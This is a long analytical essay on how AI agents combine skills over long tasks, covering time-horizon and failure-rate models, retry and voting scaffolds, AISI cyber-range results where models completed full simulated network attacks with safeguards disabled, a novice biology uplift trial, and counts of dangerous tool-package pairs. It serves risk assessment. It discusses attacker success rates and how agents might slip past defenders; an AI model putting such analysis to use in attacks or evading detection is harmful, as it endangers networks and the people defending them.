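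A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also does not always add the same difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the rapid growth in time horizons after GPT-4 may have come from models crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, but that would not explain horizons above 30 minutes.

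### A constant failure rate

A model that can do an eight-hour task often can't do a sixteen-hour task by working for two eight-hour stretches. To explain this, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. This chance is its *failure rate*, which statisticians call a hazard rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one eight-hour stretch would then have only a 25% chance of completing two.

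Under this model, success at a task of length t is

**2^(−t/h)**

so the 50% time horizon h works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. This is the error-compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord found that the curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, although it has one adjustable number instead of two.

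Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also noticed that humans did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

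### A failure rate that falls

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the failure rate really is constant by using the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive. It adds one number, the *shape*, κ:

**2^(−(t/h)^κ)**

If κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. If κ is above 1, the failure rate rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls, so the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

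Every model had a κ below 1. Hamilton puts leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans at about 0.37. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), and describes the models as clustering around 0.6. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model, not because the fit improved, since adding a second parameter always improves the fit.

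The next table shows what the three shapes imply for an agent or person with the same 50% time horizon.

| Task length | Constant rate (κ = 1) | Models (κ = 0.6) | Humans (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

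A lower κ makes success less likely on short tasks and more likely on long ones. An attacker who accepts a 5% chance of success could use an agent on tasks about 4 times as long as its 50% horizon if the failure rate is constant, and more than 11 times as long if κ = 0.6.

Hamilton interprets the result as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. Ord had raised another explanation in a footnote to his first paper, which is that mixing easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. METR's data show whether an agent finished each task, not when it failed, so the falling failure rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and 4 hours on the other half. It will complete about 45% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would then predict 20% success at two hours, but the agent will complete 36%, even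 though its failure rate never falls during any task.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that tasks differ in this way. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes lead to more, would also make the failure rate rise during a task, not fall. The Weibull result is therefore better evidence about how success varies with task length than about whether agents recover from mistakes.

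### What the trend means for limit and delay

Hamilton found no relation between a model's size and its κ. Newer and larger models improved because their overall failure rate fell. Under Ord's simpler model, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes implies an 18% chance of failing per minute of human work, and Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours implies about 0.1%.

METR has separate evidence that the shape hardly changes. When it compared several ways of fitting its data, a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and giving each model its own steepness only added noise.

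An unchanging shape does not limit the length of tasks models can complete, although it means they have not become more like humans in this respect. If the failure rate halves throughout a task while κ stays the same, the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons all grow by the same factor, which is 2 at κ = 1 and about 3.2 at κ = 0.6. This is consistent with the first study, in which the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Task length would be limited if the failure rate could not fall below some level, and METR says it has seen no sign that the growth is slowing.

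The results also constrain c, the chance that a model correctly passes a result from one part of a task to the next. Suppose a 12-hour task consists of 72 ten-minute parts, with 71 joins between them. Even if the model never makes a mistake within a part, it needs a c of at least 99% to finish half the time. If c had stopped improving at 80%, the model would almost never finish. Here c counts mistakes that the agent notices and repairs along the way as successes, and those repairs matter in practice.

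This evidence suggests that compositional weakness delays success on well-defined software tasks that take an expert up to about 16 hours, rather than preventing it. A limit on longer tasks would be hard to detect in METR's older data. Even with such a limit, models could still combine benign skills into hazards on shorter tasks.

Other kinds of work may have much shorter horizons. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, although it has found similar exponential growth in other fields. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about research tasks inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. It also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew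 much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts. The comparison weakens forecasts that apply METR's trend to all work more than it weakens METR's measurements, which come from cleaner tasks.

### Why 99% reliability is uncertain

The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's logistic curve for seven models and worse for seven others, so the data give no reason to prefer either. The curves are close in the middle of the data but differ at the ends. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic one.

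If the 50% horizon doubles every seven months and the failure rate is constant, models reach 99% success on a task about four years after they first reach 50%. With κ = 0.6, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, and the wait is about six years. At the doubling rate METR has measured since 2023, the two waits would be roughly two and four years.

Better measurement would be difficult because METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and almost none could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair, no model could score above 98%, so, as METR (2026) points out, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Hamilton calculates that telling apart failure rates of around 0.01% could take 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

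Models also occasionally fail at tasks that should be trivial, which distorts the fitted curve. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The curve became steeper because it no longer included failures on easy tasks, so the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results were now better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

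The 99% horizon matters much less to someone who can check the work and try again.

### Checking each step and trying again

Suppose a scaffold can reliably tell whether each step is right, and lets the model make up to m independent attempts at it. The step fails only if all m attempts fail, so its chance of success rises from p to

**1 − (1 − p)^m**

A model with a probability p = 0.9 of succeeding at each step would complete a 30-step chain only 4% of the time without help. One extra attempt at each step would raise that rate substantially.

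| Attempts allowed per step (m) | Success on each step | Success on 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4% |
| 2 | 99% | 74% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 99.7% |

With m = 3, the model would make about 33 attempts on average to complete all 30 steps, because most steps succeed the first time. If the scaffold could check only the final result, it would need to run the whole chain about 80 times to have the same 97% chance of at least one success. Checking after each step is more efficient because the model can retry a failed step before continuing, rather than rerunning the whole chain until one of the rare runs without mistakes occurs.

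However, the check must be good. If it accepts every correct step but also a share f of the mistakes, then even with unlimited attempts the chance that an accepted step is correct is p / (p + (1 − p)f). When f is 20%, that chance is about 97.8% for the same model, so the 30-step chain succeeds only 52% of the time. When f is 5%, the chain succeeds 85% of the time.

The attempts must also be independent. A model with an average p of 0.9 might get the same 27 of the 30 steps right every time and the other 3 wrong every time, in which case retrying would achieve nothing. GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on every attempt, which suggests that real agents are somewhere between this case and full independence. A different model, a new tool or a human hint may help more than another attempt by the same agent.

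### A million steps without a mistake

Voting can sometimes replace an outside check. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before it answers, inside a scaffold called MAKER. Reasoning models in Shojaee and colleagues' experiments had failed with around eight or nine disks.

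MAKER makes a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no record of the rest of the game. The model answers with the next move and the position it leads to. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has three more votes than any other, then puts the position from that answer in the prompt for the next move.

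If the model is right with probability p and all its mistakes are the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, a lead of v votes selects the right move with probability

**p^v / (p^v + (1 − p)^v)**

At p = 0.999, a single call per move would produce about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. With a lead of three votes, the chance of a mistake falls to about one in a billion per move, and the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake rises to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs a lead only a few votes larger.

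MAKER also discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format. Accuracy fell to around 90% once an answer passed about 700 tokens, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused. Discarding these answers helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, but the final solution contained no mistakes.

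The researchers chose conditions that suited the method. They supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, so the experiment tested execution, not planning. The steps also had to be small, because two calls that each cover several moves are less likely to agree on all of them, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. The model's mistakes had to differ from one call to the next, and the right answer had to be the most likely one. If a model is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its accuracy to 23%.

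A short computer program can also solve the Tower of Hanoi, as Lawsen had pointed out. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, but they were testing how far the method scales. In their earlier tests of single moves, accuracy hardly changed as the number of disks increased. Software carried each result to the next call, so the model never had to combine a million steps. MAKER therefore shows that the model itself needs to do little composition when someone already has a reliable procedure and can divide it into small steps. For a dangerous task, finding that procedure may be the harder part.

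### Tasks without a cheap check

Many tasks cannot be divided like this or checked easily. Some of METR's November 2026 evaluations depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Newsroom America attributes models' uneven performance partly to reinforcement learning, which has improved coding and mathematics because a program can mark the answers, but is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Easy checking therefore makes this training possible and also lets a trained agent retry failed attempts.

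Checks can also miss errors in work that looks checkable. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. It also has people review suspicious runs in case a model has passed the test without doing the task. Even a perfect check helps little if each attempt takes too many resources to repeat, or if the model never produces the right idea.

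The newest models also fall short in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, but they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. Performance on both kinds of task can improve while the gap widens, as long as progress is faster on tasks that a program can check. These results therefore suggest a longer delay for open-ended work but do not establish a permanent limit.

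Dangerous tasks differ in how easily an agent can check its work and try again. A program that exploits a software flaw either runs or crashes, and an attacker can test it privately as often as necessary. In a simulated computer network, an agent can see whether a stolen password works and can use extra computing to make more attempts. A fraudster can send a thousand scam emails and count the replies. But a failed login on a real network may alert the people defending it, who can then prevent a second attempt. A laboratory procedure may take weeks to show whether it worked, and every attempt uses up materials. For such tasks m is small, and the agent's success depends much more on getting each step right the first time.

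## Tests of whole dangerous chains in computer networks and laboratories

Breaking into a company's network and producing a virus in a laboratory both take many different skills in sequence, and one missing skill can stop the whole attempt. Tests of these tasks are more direct evidence than tests of multiplication or puzzles about whether compositional weakness limits or delays hazards, because the tasks themselves are dangerous and a model must complete the whole chain to succeed.

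### Two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks where an agent attempts a complete attack. The Last Ones imitates a company's network, with around 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, and an attack on it takes seven steps.

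The agent starts with access to the network and must work out the rest alone. AISI gives each run a token budget and records how many steps the agent completes, even if it doesn't finish. A human expert would need about 14 hours to complete The Last Ones according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, or about 20 according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

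### From two steps to thirty-two

The first of these papers compares seven models released over eighteen months. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which requires more money from an attacker but no more technical skill, improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

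The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. A human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack, but only about 6 hours for those 22 steps, or 16 minutes per step. The remaining ten would take about 48 minutes each, so most of the difficult work remained.

In April 2026 AISI reported the first complete attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model later finished in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

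If each of the 32 steps had the same independent chance p of success, finishing 3 runs in 10 would mean that p^32 = 0.3, so p would be about 0.963. Finishing 6 in 10 would mean a p of about 0.984. The newer version would then have doubled its success rate by cutting its failures from 3.7% of steps to 1.6%. Ten runs are too few to measure this precisely. A true success rate from 7% to 65% could plausibly produce 3 successes in 10, which puts p for the first version between about 0.92 and 0.99.

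This p is also a more lenient measure than the step accuracy in the horizon formula, because it is the chance that the agent gets past a step before its tokens run out, however many retries it needs.

The average number of steps gives a second estimate of p, even for models that never finished. The next table assumes that a run ends at the first step the agent cannot complete.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed | Implied p | Implied chance of finishing |
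|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 0.63 | under 1 in a million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 0.91 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0.953 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 100 million | 22 | 0.976 | 46% |

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have scored almost equally on a test of single steps, but only Mythos Preview finished the attack. The rates in the last column are probably too high, however. At those rates, Opus 4.6 should have finished about 2 runs in 10 but finished none, and Mythos Preview should have finished 4 or 5 but finished 3. Chance could explain either shortfall, but we would expect both if the later steps are harder. Mythos Preview completed about 18 steps on average in its seven unfinished runs. Getting past one or two hard steps may therefore help an attacker more than a small gain in accuracy on every step.

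These results make a fixed weakness in joining steps unlikely. If c, the chance of passing a result on correctly, had stopped rising at 0.8, a model that did every step perfectly would complete all 31 joins in only one run in a thousand. Finishing 6 runs in 10 requires c to be at least 0.98, again counting repaired mistakes as successes.

Having to combine steps may still make models less reliable. AISI also gives models self-contained exercises, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in one program. Six of these would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time with only 2.5 million tokens. It was less reliable on the range, which requires more varied skills. But the range is also longer than any of the exercises, so the lower success rate may not be caused by the need to combine steps.

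### A shorter chain that was harder

Cooling Tower has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, but models took longer to complete it. The most recent of the seven models in AISI's comparison completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range. AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer parts, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs.

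That matches the first version's success rate on The Last Ones, but over seven steps it implies a p of only 0.84. A model with that p would complete a 32-step chain 0.4% of the time. The steps of Cooling Tower must therefore be harder or larger, so the number of steps is as poor a guide to difficulty here as it was for the long puzzles. A limit that people expect only in long chains could stop a model from completing a short one, and a long chain of easy steps could become feasible first.

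### A hardened network with no planted route

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find in each of its earlier ranges, but it left none in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

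On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the network in all 12 of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
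|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely for GPT-6.2 Astra, but they do not prove that it always succeeds. A chain of 32 steps would need a per-step success rate (p) of at least 0.992 to reach 78%. Nobody can calculate p for Zero Energy, because AISI did not plan a route and the attack has no fixed list of steps.

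The test also required agents to work out which skills to combine, which many laboratory experiments do not. Skill-Mix names every skill, but on Zero Energy the agents received only an objective. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. They used knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

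A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, found a large but less abrupt improvement. Its scenarios test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, including recovering from failures along the way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. If each attack were a chain of independent, equally difficult steps, that rise would mean roughly 60% fewer failures per step.

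An improvement of that size does not explain the Zero Energy result. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes make a true success rate below about 76% unlikely. If the only change had been 60% fewer failures per step, GPT-5.6 Sol should have succeeded about half the time, but it never did. The comparison is rough because the two tests contain different tasks, but it suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked an ability that the whole attack required, possibly the ability to do the original research that AISI observed.

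Irregular also asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges in the "Hard" category, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

### How the ranges differ from real networks

The ranges' most important omission is an active defender. The two earlier ranges had none and did not penalize agents for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to an attack in progress.

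Defenders could restore much of the error compounding that retries remove. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing the agent and shutting it out at each of 32 steps. The agent would escape notice only 19% of the time, so an attack that succeeds 6 times in 10 without defenders would succeed about 1 time in 9 with them. Each retry would add another chance of discovery. A careful agent might be harder to notice, but evaluators can't measure whether an agent can be careful on a range without defenders, where it has no reason to be.

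A configuration error on Zero Energy also let the agents reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines, so they could skip an early part of the chain. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, which suggests that the rest of the chain was difficult. But the result does not show how often the Astra models would have succeeded from the starting point AISI intended.

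Zorz lists several other differences. The network was small, had no real users and did not rely on cloud services, although most companies now do. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The agents also had one narrow goal.

AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards so that the models would not refuse the task. The test therefore measured s, the chance of success once a model tries. Safeguards on public models reduce a, the chance of an attempt, so the result is a better guide to what someone with a stolen copy of the model could do than to what an ordinary user could.

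The test setup may also have held the models back, as AISI expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or guidance from a person could improve the results. In separate tests with Irregular, AISI found that models kept succeeding more often as they received more tokens, and that newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. A fixed budget can therefore make a new model look less capable than it is.

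Models can also find chains in real systems. AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in one such system so that its engineers could repair them, and one weakness took five steps to exploit. The engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought that a routine review would probably have missed it. This is a clear example of models combining steps that each attract little attention, although the engineers wanted the models to find the weakness.

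Despite the lack of defenders, the NCSC responded to the December result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess their resilience.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Laboratory tests have produced much weaker results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI tools.

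The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included some they didn't need. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

The main measure was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

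The models did help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate at every step except the final step of assembling DNA.

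Only 12 people with access to language models completed the DNA task, the weak part of the chain, so at most 16% of that group could have completed all three central tasks, however much they improved at the other two.

The trial could also have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would complete the central tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence that these models did not give beginners a very large advantage on average, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

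Even the few people who succeeded did not complete a whole dangerous chain. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did each task separately instead of using their product from one task in the next. The trial therefore did not test whether they could link the tasks, as a real attempt would require.

### Where the beginners went wrong

Biologists often attribute such failures to a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people gain by doing the work. Hong and colleagues found some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. As the weeks passed, people with models also became less convinced that the models were useful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

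But some failures that seemed to come from hands-on work began on the computer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of those 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

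| Stage of the DNA task | People with language models |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Among people with a workable plan, 12 of 56 (21%) succeeded on the original count and 12 of 29 (41%) on the new count. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate may be too high, since people who planned badly might also have made more mistakes in the laboratory.

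The distinction matters because a model can improve at planning without anyone getting better at hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 often gave wrong advice, especially when questions were poorly written. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so that part of the obstacle was short-lived.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a similar weakness. Models could find the pieces they needed for a DNA design in online databases but struggled to complete the whole design and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order, which is a failure of composition in the strict sense.

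### From answering questions to finishing the work

Models from the same period did much better when the task required only a written answer. AISI found that the best models beat experts with doctorates by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions, and by up to 90% at diagnosing problems in laboratory experiments. People without scientific training also wrote better experimental plans with a model than with the internet alone.

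*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Those who used language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The next table compares this result with AISI's finding on experimental plans and with the laboratory trial.

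| What beginners had to do | Effect of adding language models to the internet | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Answer biology questions on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Write a workable experimental plan | 4.7 times the odds of success | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Complete a typical laboratory task | 1.4 times the success rate | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Complete all three central laboratory tasks | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |

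The rows are not exactly comparable, because the studies used different participants, models and measures. Odds ratios also make an effect look larger than success rates do. If 10% of people could write a workable plan without a model, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that to 34%. Even so, the benefit is much smaller in the laboratory than on the computer.

One reason may be that beginners do not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than beginners did with the models' help. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less, and 40% of the group with access to models never uploaded a picture to one.

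People therefore cannot always make up for a model's weakness at combining skills, because a beginner may lose or misuse information the model supplied correctly. When a beginner uses a chatbot, the low c may result from how the two interact. A trained biologist would probably lose less, so a trial with beginners does not measure how much the same models would help an expert.

### Whether laboratory work means a longer delay

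The laboratory and cyber range results differ partly because the tests were run at different times. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and no model completed The Last Ones until April 2026. If AISI had counted only full completions of that attack in the summer of 2025, it would have recorded none. The trial's low completion rate therefore does not show that laboratory chains will take longer to become achievable.

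A better reason to expect a longer delay is that feedback is harder to get in biology. A computer can check a candidate solution in mathematics or programming almost for free, but Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a biological experiment is slow and expensive and may give only part of the answer.

Suppose a procedure has five steps, and each step takes a week and works half the time. If a researcher can check each step before going on, the procedure takes ten weeks on average. If only the final product shows whether every step worked, the researcher needs 32 complete runs on average, or about three years. An agent that can attempt each step in a minute would need ten minutes on average in the first case and under three hours in the second.

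Experiments also often fail without showing why. OpenAI created a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks partly because existing tests tend to use charts and images selected for scientific papers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that, in practice, scientists have to interpret failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations.

Choosing the next attempt well matters more when each one is expensive, and current models are not good at it. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to choose the next step. They scored each choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria on average.

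The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but didn't recognise when to use it. Each agent tried each task only once, and a choice that differed from the laboratory's could still have been reasonable. But the result resembles the gap between using skills that a prompt names and working out which skills a task needs. On Zero Energy, models could close that gap by running many quick experiments of their own.

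Better models could shorten the laboratory delay even if experiments remain slow. In the five-week example, raising the success rate of each step from 50% to 90% would cut the average time from ten weeks to less than six if the researcher can check every step. If only the final product shows whether the procedure worked, the average would fall from about three years to less than nine weeks. No gain in accuracy could reduce it below five weeks, because the experiments take that long. Advice alone may not be enough to give a beginner a 90% success rate. Hong and colleagues mention that tools that automate laboratory work could make future results differ from theirs, since a machine that carries out the steps would not depend on a beginner's manual skill.

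## Counts of dangerous combinations among individually safe tools

Cyber ranges and laboratory trials measure how often someone completes a dangerous chain that the testers already know about, but not how many dangerous chains exist. Researchers have begun to count these chains among the software tools that agents use, which gives a measured value for the danger share, h.

That value applies to skill packages, not to the skills a model learns in training. A package either can or can't send data over a network, and a program can check which by scanning its code. Learned skills come in degrees and have no code to scan, and nobody has a list of which are dangerous together.

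### Rules that need several inputs

In an ordinary graph, an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to gain the second. Spera uses a *hypergraph*, in which an arrow can start from several capabilities and takes effect only when all of them are present. The example that proves his theorem has one such arrow, from two harmless capabilities to a forbidden one.

A program can check a larger system by starting with the agent's capabilities, adding whatever the rules produce from them, and repeating until nothing new appears. In Spera's worked example, a travel agent starts with only the ability to interpret a request and access to the customer's profile. After five rounds it can offer a discounted bundle, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and insurance, all three together. A dangerous capability could also emerge this way, several steps from anything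 in the starting set.

Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied for decades how separate permissions combine into greater ones. His theorem proves only that safe parts can be unsafe together, and doesn't establish that this happens often. He also examined 900 records of tasks that used several tools and found that 42.6% included a step requiring several inputs at once. Because these were ordinary tasks, the figure shows that such steps are common but doesn't measure how many of them lead to harm.

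### From 22% of pairs to about 4%

Wang and colleagues tried to measure directly what share of combinations are dangerous. They downloaded 1,520 packages from ClawHub, a public registry, and scanned each for signs of the eight abilities on their list. On their own, 869 packages matched at least one of the ten forbidden patterns. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and in 47,075 of those pairs (22.25%) the two packages together matched a pattern.

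The scanner overcounts because it searches for certain words and phrases in a package's description as well as in its code. Even a phrase like "no API keys needed" can trigger a match. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues drew 20 matches at random for each pattern. Two language models judged whether each match was a real risk, and then a human auditor, who could see both judgments, made the final decision.

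| Forbidden pattern | Share of all matches | Real risks in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Read files and send data out | 42.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Read environment settings and send data out | 22.6% | 5 of 20 |
| Use credentials and send data out | 17.2% | 5 of 20 |
| Use credentials, read files and send data out | 8.9% | 5 of 20 |
| Read system information and send data out | 3.8% | 3 of 20 |
| Five other patterns | 4.9% | 19 of 100 |

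When each pattern is weighted by how common it is, an estimated 18.2% of matches were real risks, with a confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. The estimate depends heavily on the most common pattern, for which the auditor upheld only two matches. A third would have raised the estimate by about two percentage points.

Turning this into a share of pairs requires an assumption, because one pair can match several patterns. The 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches. Wang and colleagues assume that a pair's matches are either all real or all false, so they apply the 18.2% to pairs as well. By that estimate, 4.05% of all pairs are dangerous, or about 8,600. If every real match belonged to a different pair, the share would be 6.78%. If each dangerous pair had three real matches, it would be about 2.3%.

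The true share could also be higher than any of these figures, because the auditor reviewed only pairs flagged by the scanner, which detects only ten patterns. Nobody has checked whether a second auditor, working without the models' judgments, would reach the same decisions.

At a share of 4%, someone who installed 10 of these packages at random would have, on average, about two dangerous pairs out of 45. With 20 packages, they would have about eight out of 190. In practice, many users will also have packages that match a pattern on their own. Two packages picked at random from all 1,520 would have an 82% chance of including at least one such package.

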